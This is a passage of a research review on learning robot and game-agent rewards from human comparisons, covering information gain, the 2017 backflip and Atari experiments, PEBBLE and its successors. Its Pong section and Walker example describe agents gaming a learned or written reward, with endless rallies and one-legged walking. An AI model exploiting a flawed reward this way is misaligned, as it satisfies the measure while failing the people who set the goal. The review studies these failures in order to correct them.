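| Lane or swerve | 73% and 12% | 0.43 | 0.98 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.30 bits |

A question that compares two identical trajectories now gets the lowest possible score. The computation takes about as long as it does for volume removal. A similar guarantee holds for the information gained if the robot chooses from a finite set of questions and sampling errors are negligible.

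In a less extreme example from the same paper, a household robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. It initially treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

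Suppose that reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from a person's favourite speed. The two options' rewards then differ by at most 0.2, so even someone who wants the robot to move very slowly chooses the slower option only 55% of the time. The answer yields about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 and 8 m/s divides the range at the same place and gets the same volume removal score of 0.5, but the answer yields about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. It yields less than a full bit because people whose favourite speed is close to 5 m/s could still choose either option.

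### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two criteria in four simulations: a linear system, the driving task, the ball-tossing robot, and Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to reach for an object among obstacles. For each simulation, they drew 100 random weight vectors as true rewards and had simulated users answer with Bradley–Terry noise. They measured the angle between the learned and the true weights. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four simulations and to fewer wrong answers, especially in the early questions. The simulated users' errors followed exactly the noise model that the learner used, and the researchers say the method can only be as good as its model of the person.

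The tests with people therefore matter more. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations and twelve in the experiment with a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion was used for each. In all three tasks they rated the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart on those questions.

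At the end of the two simulations, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one for the reward learned using information gain. There was no such test with Fetch, because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation. The Fetch experiment therefore supports the claim that the questions were easier but provides no evidence about the resulting behaviour. All participants had begun by ranking the features, described in plain language, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. This probably helped the model fit their answers, since they already knew what they were supposed to weigh.

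### "About equal" and when to stop

Another way to deal with a hard question is to let the person decline to choose. In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also tried a third answer, "about equal", and adapted the formula to it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − lead of A))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + lead of A))

The remaining probability goes to "about equal", and δ is the smallest difference the person can notice. With δ = 1, the value the researchers used, a person comparing two equally good trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, the chances are 88% for A, 10% for "about equal" and 2% for B. When δ is zero, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

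With this option, a pair of identical trajectories no longer maximizes volume removal. This improved the method's results, but information gain still learned faster. The option also reduced the number of wrong answers under either criterion. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of the four tasks, because these answers contain information too. If somebody finds a fast drive near other cars about as good as a slow one at a distance, the differences in speed and distance must roughly offset each other. The option helped even when the learner had to estimate δ along with the weights.

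Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. Each question has a threshold in bits, and the robot stops when no available question is expected to yield more than its threshold. For example, if every threshold is 0.2 bits and the best question is expected to yield 0.15, the robot stops. Continuing in the hope of a better question would not help because, on average, earlier answers can only reduce the information a later question adds.

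Nobody knows how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, so Bıyık and colleagues set the cost using 100 simulated users, choosing the level at which learning had begun to flatten out. In tests with 100 other simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best moment. One version of the cost also favoured pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, because people may find them easier to interpret.

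### A better reward or better behaviour

Later work found weaknesses in information gain as well. When the robot is nearly certain of the weights, the most informative trajectories are those that its current estimate rates as equally good. They may be equally bad, in which case someone who has answered many questions sees no sign that the robot is improving. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes this drawback and combines information gain with CMA-ES, the optimiser that APRIL was compared with. The combined method also favours trajectories that look clearly different to the person.

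*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that volume removal and information gain both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. Many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on distinctions that will never affect what it does. The paper proposes a more general objective for choosing questions.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduces CRED, a method that designs the environment for each question as well as the trajectories. With ten simulated users, CRED reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in a grid world and by 97% in a route-planning task on street maps, compared with the best alternative. But the accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. The street-map policies had little room to improve because a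 strong built-in reward for reaching the destination made them about 90% accurate before the first question. A follow-up, *CRED* (2026), argues that methods limited to one fixed environment or a store of old trajectories miss informative questions.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also constructs questions from a continuous range of options rather than selecting them from a list. One application is tuning a simulated mobile robot's controller using a person's choices instead of a written measure of good performance.

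### When the features leave something out

All of these criteria choose among rewards that the model can express. The four driving features don't measure how smooth the ride is. Suppose a passenger gets carsick when the car brakes and accelerates in quick succession, and two trajectories differ in this but have the same values on all four features. Every w gives them equal rewards and predicts a 50/50 answer. The passenger could easily choose between them, but the comparison's calculated information gain is zero, so the robot has no reason to ask for it.

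The passenger's discomfort will still influence other answers. If the jerky trajectories in the comparisons also tend to be the fast ones, the robot will infer that the passenger dislikes speed. More questions will make it more confident in the weights that best fit the answers, but no sequence of questions can recover the preference for a smooth ride, because none of the weights represents it. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the researchers built every true reward from the same features the learner used.

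A feature can also have the wrong form. The speed feature in the driving task is the average of (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed. Its weight can represent how much a passenger minds departures from a speed of 1, but not a preference for driving at 0.8. An engineer has already written the target speed into the feature, and it can be misspecified like any other part of a hand-written reward.

Bıyık and Sadigh named hand-made features as a limitation and hoped to learn features from comparisons instead. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) took a step in that direction in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can fit curved relationships. It can learn that a medium speed is best without an engineer specifying the speed, though it still needs inputs that contain the relevant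 information.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) trains a neural network on people's answers to comparisons to supply an additional feature. The questions depended entirely on the hand-made features, and the network was trained only after all the answers had been collected. It could therefore learn a missing consideration only if the trajectories being compared happened to differ in it. The paper leaves alternating between learning features and asking questions to future work.

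Even when the list of features is complete, a person may teach some of them poorly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but is much less careful about how close it comes to people. A robot that learns from these demonstrations starts with a misleading estimate of the weight on distance from people, and has to use its first questions to correct that estimate.

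Their method sorts the features before the first question to set a starting point for learning. It keeps what the robot learned about the laptop from the demonstrations, discards what they seemed to imply about people, and sets the weight for an apple on the table close to zero because a language model classifies the apple as irrelevant. Questions chosen for information gain then tend to be about distance to people, and the robot tells the person to concentrate on that. In simulations with a robot arm, the new starting point did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when there were few questions. In a user study, both the starting point and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other.

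The approach assumes that the list of candidate features is complete, and it introduces a new way to miss a feature that is on the list. If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature, the robot starts with a weight near zero for it. When the robot tells people what to concentrate on, its formula ignores every other feature in their answers, so more answers of this kind cannot correct the mistake.

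The most thorough remedy is to have a neural network calculate the reward directly from what the robot observes. But calculating information gain requires many samples from the distribution of possible rewards, which are easy to draw with four weights but take a great deal of computation with the thousands or millions in a network. Many researchers have instead measured disagreement among several separately trained networks.

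Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a way to calculate information gain for networks with less computation. They first train a network on a small set of answers and record the main directions in which its weights move. They then treat the network as uncertain only along those directions. After every answer, they revise the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate and its uncertainty with each new measurement. On standard collections of recorded robot behaviour, the method learned about as well as four alternatives, or better, and ran much faster. Policies trained on its rewards were competitive with those from the other methods.

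This makes it possible to choose questions carefully without a list of features. But the questions in these experiments came from a fixed pool of recorded trajectories, whereas the robot in the 2017 driving experiments could construct a situation it had never encountered and ask about it.

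## The 2017 deep reinforcement learning experiments: a backflip from 900 comparisons

In 2017, the year of the first driving experiments, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried comparisons on tasks for which nobody had prepared a list of features, including controlling simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their reward models are neural networks that take the agent's observations as input, such as the last four frames of an Atari screen. Most of the calculations from the driving experiments can't be done with networks this large, so the method uses rough substitutes and asks for hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

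### Three processes at once

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first lets the agent act and trains its policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The third fits the reward model to the person's answers. The agent therefore keeps training while the person is thinking, and the reward it trains on keeps changing. The researchers chose policy gradient methods because this family of training algorithms had already worked with changing rewards elsewhere.

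The person sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The method discards the "can't tell" answers. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The two clips usually start from different situations because the researchers, unlike Wilson and colleagues, did not assume they could put the agent into any state. One clip may show a player on a later level with more lives. The instructions told people to ignore this and judge only what happened in the clip.

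The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained separately on its own random sample of the answers. The agent received the average of their predictions as its reward. For each network, the researchers set aside about 37% of the answers to check that it had not just memorised the rest. They adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the loss on these held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

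They also changed the Bradley–Terry formula. In that formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as one clip's lead grows, but people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

P′(A over B) = 0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a lead of 5 and the person picks B. Under the original formula, the loss is 5.01 and the answer pushes the lead down with a gradient of 0.99. Under the changed formula, the loss is 2.88 and the gradient is only 0.11. The loss can never exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3, so a mistaken click has little effect. But a correct answer has just as little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong, so it takes several such answers to change the prediction.

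The researchers also rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, which let them keep the usual training settings. An error in this step can stop the agent from learning. Matthew Rahtz (2018), who rebuilt the system on his own and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, spent a couple of months on agents that would not learn, even though his reward model predicted the answers well. The cause was the way his code normalised the rewards and the screen images.

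To choose questions, the method draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if the networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that clip A wins, but a poor one if all three predict 50%. Every network predicts 50% for two identical clips, so this rule avoids asking for a comparison between them, the absurd question that volume removal favours. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and said that, ideally, the method would ask the question whose answer has the highest expected value.

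The rate of questions falls as training goes on. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy at the very start. After that the rate is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of time steps so far. It has halved after 2 million steps and is down to a quarter after 6 million. Early answers matter because an agent that starts out on a bad reward model may learn habits it never loses, and later ones matter because the agent keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained. In the Atari games, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that a large stock of old ones does not drown out the new.

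### Keeping hints out of the environment

Many standard tasks end an attempt as soon as something goes wrong, such as when a walking robot falls over. This reveals much of the task to the agent, even when the reward model has learned nothing. For example, an agent might have to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward model that predicts a reward of 1 for every step. If the attempt ends when the pole falls, a fall after 50 steps earns a total of 50 and a fall after 500 steps earns 500. An agent trained on this constant reward will therefore learn to balance the pole.

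According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of algorithms for learning from people, a method can succeed in common versions of the pole and mountain car tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Some algorithms are biased towards one sign by design, so they look good or bad for reasons unrelated to learning. By default, the library does not allow training a reward from comparisons in tasks whose length can vary.

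Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the answers to the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, so it saw one continuous game. They also blacked out the score, because a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it, and covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

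The researchers also made the robots' tasks easier to teach by removing the standard penalty for using a lot of force in the joints, since a person watching a clip can't see force. That is reasonable, but the experiments therefore left out a part of the original reward that people could not have conveyed.

### Robots with 700 answers, games with 5,500

The eight robot tasks included running with one, two or four legs, swimming, reaching for a target and balancing a pole. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm answered most of the questions, and one of the researchers answered those for two tasks. With 700 answers, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. The researchers also tried a synthetic teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, a person's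 answer was between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. Each result with people comes from a single run, while the others are averages over five.

With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward helps agents more along the way, because the reward model assigns positive reward to anything that is usually followed by high reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that small differences in the scale of the rewards, or in a bonus for varied actions, might also be responsible.

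On the four-legged robot, called Ant, human feedback clearly worked better than the synthetic teacher's. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and only then to consider how fast it moved to the right. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less, so the credit belongs partly to the instructions. For the one-legged Hopper, the instructions even specified which joint counts as the robot's centre, and that height should decide between two clips with similar forward movement. On these tasks, people were applying a rule that the researchers had already written down. The results show that people's answers can convey such a rule to the agent, but not that they can replace it.

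The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 answers per game from contractors, who had to play the game for five minutes before judging it. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the synthetic teacher were enough to match or approach training on the real score. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers eventually reached that level, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never did, though they improved a lot. People's answers were mostly as good as the synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 of them often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the difference may have come from mistakes, disagreement among contractors, and uneven working hours, which bunched the answers together in narrow stretches of training.

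In Enduro, where the player earns points by overtaking other cars, the agent trained on the contractors' answers beat the one trained by the same algorithm on the score. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. However, a different algorithm, DQN, reached a similar level from the score alone.

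In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. Agents trained on people's answers never got past the first level, although synthetic answers eventually worked. The researchers guess that clips of under two seconds from this game are confusing to watch. Three of them wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), that the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". The paper reports a better result for Breakout, with a score of 20 using synthetic answers and 50 with enough of them.

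### Teaching a backflip

All of these tasks already had a reward, which let the researchers score the results. The method is meant for tasks that have none, so they also taught three new behaviours. In the best known, Hopper, a simulated body consisting of a single jointed leg, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, or under four seconds per comparison. The agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The simulator runs much faster than the real world, but a physical robot would have needed nearly three days of continuous practice.

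For comparison, OpenAI also had people write a reward for the backflip by hand. It took them two hours, and they published the result, which amounts to

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The formula gives the agent more reward for spinning backwards faster, and more still if it is high off the ground, drives its joints hard and moves backwards as it spins. An agent trained on this formula performed backflips, but OpenAI describes them as a lot less elegant than the ones learned from comparisons. This may be because the formula has no term for landing or for how the body should look in the air. A person comparing two clips can consider both without having thought of them beforehand.

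This is the most direct test of the remedy in the 2017 work because it sets comparisons against a hand-written reward for the same goal. Comparisons took half the time and produced the better flip. But the test was small, with one task and one formula, and nobody scored the flips. The researchers who judged which flip was more elegant had also given the 900 answers. DeepMind's announcement describes new behaviours learned from as little as 30 minutes of feedback "from a non-expert", but according to the paper, the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for all three new behaviours. The formula also didn't fail in the way the boat race reward did. It took an engineer two hours to write and produced a real, if ugly, backflip. The result supports the claim that people can convey details of a movement faster by judging it than by describing it in code.

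The other two behaviours support this. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, again in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 answers to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It managed this for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed with the weather and the time of day. The reward model's predictions presumably depended on the scenery as well as the position of the cars.

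Rahtz successfully repeated the Enduro experiment with his own answers, using a version of the game cut short so that the weather stays the same. He writes in the notes to his published code that he ended up giving answers for nearly every position a car can have on the track. He couldn't tell how far the network had generalised and how far it had memorised examples. If it mostly memorised, success in Enduro is weak evidence that the method would work on tasks with too many situations for anyone to cover.

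### Thirty-six dollars of labour

The backflip took 900 comparisons, while APRIL had needed only about 15 rankings, but each of APRIL's rankings took longer because a person had to watch a whole trajectory. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much of people's time.

They also worked out the cost of training an Atari agent. Renting a machine for the roughly one-day training run cost about $25. Giving 5,000 answers took a person about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the computer already cost nearly as much as the person, they concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns.

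That conclusion holds only where anyone can judge the clips. An hour of a surgeon's time costs far more than $7.25, so if surgeons had to judge them, computing would be a smaller share of the total cost. The $25 also covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months. Near the end, he found that settings he had thought reliable succeeded in only one run out of three on a toy task, moving a dot to the middle of a square.

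### Clips, scores and the choice of questions

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. After each change they trained again with synthetic answers, using 700 for each robot task and usually 5,500 for each game.

The researchers tried replacing the clips with single frames only on the robots, and each answer became much less useful. This can't be because single frames are hard to judge, since the synthetic teacher never gets confused. Clips have a further advantage when people do the judging. People need a moment to grasp what is going on in any clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds hardly made their answers faster. Above that, answer time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in this proportional range, because longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less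 per frame.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of clip length when they trained a simulated running robot with *LEMUR*, a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting goals. Each teacher gave 300 answers about clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents trained on shorter clips learned faster at first and then levelled off, while those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

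Replacing the comparisons with exact scores made performance much worse on the robot tasks and made no consistent difference in the games. The method was designed to ask about pairs on which the three networks disagreed, but in some tasks this led to worse agents than picking pairs at random. Rahtz also found in his early experiments that random pairs gave him a better chance of successful training, so he dropped the ensemble. He wondered whether choosing by disagreement might lead to too many questions about strange clips and too few about ordinary ones.

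Part of the trouble comes from the formula. Suppose three networks estimate A's lead over B as −1, 0 and 1 points. They then predict that A wins with a probability of 27%, 50% and 73%. If their estimates are 3, 4 and 5, the predictions are 95%, 98% and 99%. The networks disagree equally about the reward in both cases, but their predictions vary far more in the first, where the clips are about equally good. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves a general version of this and concludes that the rule tends to select clips that people can hardly tell apart. But people's difficulty with similar clips cannot explain the poor results in the 2017 ablations, because the answers there came from the synthetic teacher, which picks the clip with the higher true reward and declares a tie only when the two are equal. Another possible cause is that the networks are too similar. *PB²* (2025) reports that ensembles of reward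 models quickly lose their diversity, and when that happens their disagreement no longer measures what they have yet to learn.

The evidence since then is mixed. *LEMUR* found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave a consistent but modest gain over choosing at random, smaller than the effect of clip length. Zhou and Biyik tested three selection rules, including disagreement, with five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule under which all five did at least as well as with random questions. But *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout, because it had reliably led to the best policies among the rules that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks with simulated teachers. These results suggest that careful selection can help with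 neural networks, but that the gain depends on the task and on how well one measures uncertainty. The large savings from the driving experiments, where four weights described the whole reward, will not necessarily carry over.

### Pong without new answers

The remaining ablation is the most relevant to reward hacking. The researchers collected all the answers at the beginning of training, so the agent then had to learn from a frozen reward model. Later Atari experiments examined this condition more closely.

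In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. Some of the agents trained on early answers learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They kept returning the ball, repeating the same sequence of movements endlessly. The true reward for such a rally is zero, which is much better than the steady losses of an untrained player but much worse than winning.

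Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because an agent encounters different situations as it learns. In Pong, the problem probably starts with a beginner agent that misses nearly every ball. Clips of its play show many lost points and hardly any won ones, so the comparisons teach the reward model that losing a point is bad but provide little information about the value of winning one. An agent trained on that reward can then get the highest reward by keeping a rally going forever.

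Leike and colleagues instead emphasize that when the answers stop early, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has received no feedback, and it may estimate them too high. On their account, the agent had found that it got more reward from hitting the ball back and forth than from winning or losing a point. This goes further than the paper's explanation. If the reward model had only overlooked the value of winning, the agent would have had no reason to try to score, but it would also have had no reason to prefer a rally to a win.

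An observation by Rahtz suggests how a learned reward could come to favor long rallies over winning points. His own model in Pong seemed to predict a small positive reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic teacher judged only by points. Hitting the ball often leads to winning the point, and this kind of intermediate reward may have allowed 1,400 answers to beat the true reward on the robots. But it also resembles the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners, because the agent can keep collecting it by prolonging the rally instead of winning the point. Rahtz's model kept receiving answers, and his agent learned to win. It is unknown whether the models in the 2017 ablation also rewarded hits.

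New answers can correct either error. Once the agent starts to play long rallies, clips of them appear in the comparisons. When the teacher compares a rally clip with one in which the agent scores, it prefers the scoring clip, and the predicted reward for winning rises relative to that for hitting the ball. This works only if the agent still scores occasionally, because the teacher rates two rally clips as equal. A human teacher must also notice the fault, which people failed to do when a robot only appeared to grasp an object.

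In Pong, 5,500 synthetic answers spread throughout training produced a competent player, while 5,000 collected at the start sometimes produced one that rallied endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

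## PEBBLE and its successors: fewer comparisons for simulated locomotion and manipulation

The 2017 experiments trained agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. These algorithms cope well with a changing reward but need a great deal of experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that on-policy training also wastes the teacher's answers. They switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly.

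### Explore, ask, relabel

Before anyone answers a question, PEBBLE's agent explores alone for about 10,000 steps. An untrained policy moves the joints at random, and a teacher can learn little from two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. In this phase the agent's only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state in memory)

A posture at a distance of 2 from that neighbour gets a reward of 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.5 gets −0.69. The agent therefore keeps trying new postures, and the first clips show clearly different behaviours.

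The teacher then compares pairs of clips, and PEBBLE learns a reward from the answers with three networks, as the 2017 method did. It usually selects pairs for which the predicted probability that the teacher prefers one clip to the other is closest to 50%.

Reusing old experience creates a new problem, because the memory stores each step with the reward the model assigned at the time. Suppose an early reward model assigns +0.8 to kicking while lying on the back, and later answers lower this to −0.5. If three quarters of the remembered kicks still carry the old label, their average reward is 0.475, so the agent keeps learning that kicking is good although the current model rates it as bad. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every step in memory whenever the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no new answers or practice. It also lets the agent learn the task from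 steps stored during its exploration phase, when it had no task reward.

On a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further. With 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 answers, it did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

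PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, but it used 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At the 2017 pace of three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons.

In the tests with human feedback, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 team had used 900, and taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They showed the results on video but didn't score them, so nobody knows whether their backflip was as good as the 2017 team's.

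Their test with a two-legged robot called Walker bears more directly on reward misspecification. An agent trained on the benchmark's own written reward, which many researchers use as the standard of success, earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Lee and colleagues corrected this fault with 200 human answers, training Walker to use both legs.

### Using the behaviour nobody judged

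Most of the behaviour in PEBBLE's memory never appears in a comparison. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses it by having the reward model label some pairs of clips. If the model is more than 99% confident (99.9% in some tasks) that one of two unjudged clips would be preferred, SURF trains it on that prediction as if it were an answer.

These pseudo-labels help by pushing the model towards confident predictions about behaviour the teacher hasn't compared, though they add no new information about what the teacher wants. They can also reinforce mistakes the model is already confident about, and SURF did worse when the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 95%.

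SURF also crops the clips, assuming that a teacher who prefers one clip to another would have the same preference between slightly shorter segments of the two, always of equal length. In a task where the arm opens a window, SURF matched SAC's performance with 400 synthetic answers, while Lee and colleagues had reported 2,500 for PEBBLE.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns pseudo-labels to pairs of clips from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. It does this before training the reward model, using a score calculated for each pair.

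The reward model can also learn what actions lead to from behaviour that no one has judged. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* introduces REED, in which part of the reward network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. This part trains on every step the agent has taken and represents its prediction in a learned internal code, which a final layer turns into a reward. Two actions with similar outcomes get similar codes, so a comparison involving one also affects the predicted reward for the other.

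The REED experiments express each score as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earns, averaged over training. With 50 comparisons, one version of REED scored 63% to 66% on three locomotion tasks. PEBBLE scored 21% to 38% with 50 comparisons and 56% to 86% with 500. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 83% for one task, but in its results table that figure is listed for a rival method, MRN.

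The same version of REED collapsed on both arm tasks, possibly because the network gave every state the same code, which makes the next state trivially easy to predict. Another version has to pick the true next state from a set of candidates, which it can't do if every state has the same code. This version worked on the arm tasks, but with 50 comparisons on the four-legged robot it scored 31%, below plain PEBBLE.

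### Reward models with previous experience

PEBBLE, SURF and REED all train a reward model from scratch for each task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) instead pretrains the reward model on other tasks. It uses meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. Whenever new answers arrive, the method returns to the pretrained weights and adapts them to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the previous fit.

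On six new arm tasks, the method needed between 200 and 2,500 synthetic answers, a twentieth of the largest PEBBLE budgets, and succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. Pretraining, however, used 1.5 million comparisons (6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten other tasks). These took no human time because a program worked out the answers from the tasks' written rewards. The method therefore suits a robot that already has many well-specified tasks to pretrain on. Hejna and Sadigh also suggest pretraining without written rewards, by treating the behaviour of a policy trained for a task as better than that of policies trained for other tasks.

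Needing fewer comparisons made it practical to test these methods with a person. One user, who knew the benchmarks well, gave between 36 and 100 answers per task. From these answers, the pretrained method learned to close a window, but PEBBLE never did. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door, probably because the arm can close it by slamming into it. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as in earlier tasks, although this task did not require it.

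Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation with synthetic answers and then ran them on a real robot arm. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. The researchers defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm.

Muslimani and Taylor instead pretrain the reward model on low-quality data. Such data is much easier to obtain than data from solved tasks, and it can still help the model learn which behaviour deserves a low reward.

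### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's deliberate exploration ends before the first question. Later, the agent may settle into behaviour that the reward model likes and never find anything better to show the teacher. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the exploration going with a method called RUNE, which adds a bonus for steps on which the three reward networks disagree:

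reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

If the networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus is only about 0.01. The bonus shrinks further as β decays during training, so that the agent concentrates increasingly on the learned reward.

The bonus raised PEBBLE's success rate from 80% to 100% at closing a door, using 500 comparisons, and from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer, using 5,000. On the door task, RUNE may have done no more than avoid a single failed run. Each figure is an average over five runs, and one failed run and four perfect ones would produce both the 80% average and the reported spread of 40 percentage points around it.

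A bonus on the reward affects exploration only gradually, as the policy learns from it. *UBP2* (2026) instead plans ahead with learned models of the reward, of how the world responds to actions, and of the long-term value of each situation. It scores plans higher if they have a high predicted return or would resolve uncertainty in any of the three models. It also selects clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty for the teacher to compare. In most of the tasks tested, it succeeded earlier than both model-free methods and planning that ignored uncertainty.

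### A better reward model that does not help the policy

All these methods are meant to improve the reward model, but an answer can improve it without helping the agent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot learning to grasp blocks. The question that would most improve its reward model is about not hurting people. The answer is correct and important, but it doesn't help the robot learn to pick up a block.

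Hu and colleagues trained agents to cross a square from one point to another with only eight comparisons. Comparisons chosen at random from stored behaviour, or because reward networks disagreed about them, mostly covered places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when the comparisons came only from recent behaviour. The reward it learned differed from the true one and penalised detours more strictly.

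They support the argument with a bound on how wrong the agent can be about the long-term value of its current behaviour:

average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error over the steps that the current policy takes, γ is the discount factor, and α is the error that the learning algorithm adds. With γ = 0.99, as in the main experiments, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to a value error of 1. The formula does not include the reward model's errors on behaviour that the policy never shows, so a question about such behaviour can lower the model's overall error without changing ε.

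In most tasks, Hu and colleagues drew the pairs for comparison at random from the ten most recent trajectories. They also took half of the agent's training data from recent behaviour and made 20 cropped copies of each labelled pair. With 100 comparisons, a walking robot trained this way scored 803 out of about 1,000, compared with 611 for SURF, 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for SAC with the true reward. Changing only the source of the pairs improved considerably on PEBBLE. Performance fell when they drew a fifth or half of the pairs from the agent's whole memory instead.

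This helps to explain why, in methods built on PEBBLE, choosing comparisons carefully has often worked little better than choosing them at random. It cannot explain why selecting by disagreement gave weak results in 2017, because the on-policy methods used then took their clips from current behaviour. The problem began with PEBBLE, which keeps past behaviour in a replay buffer and draws clips from it.

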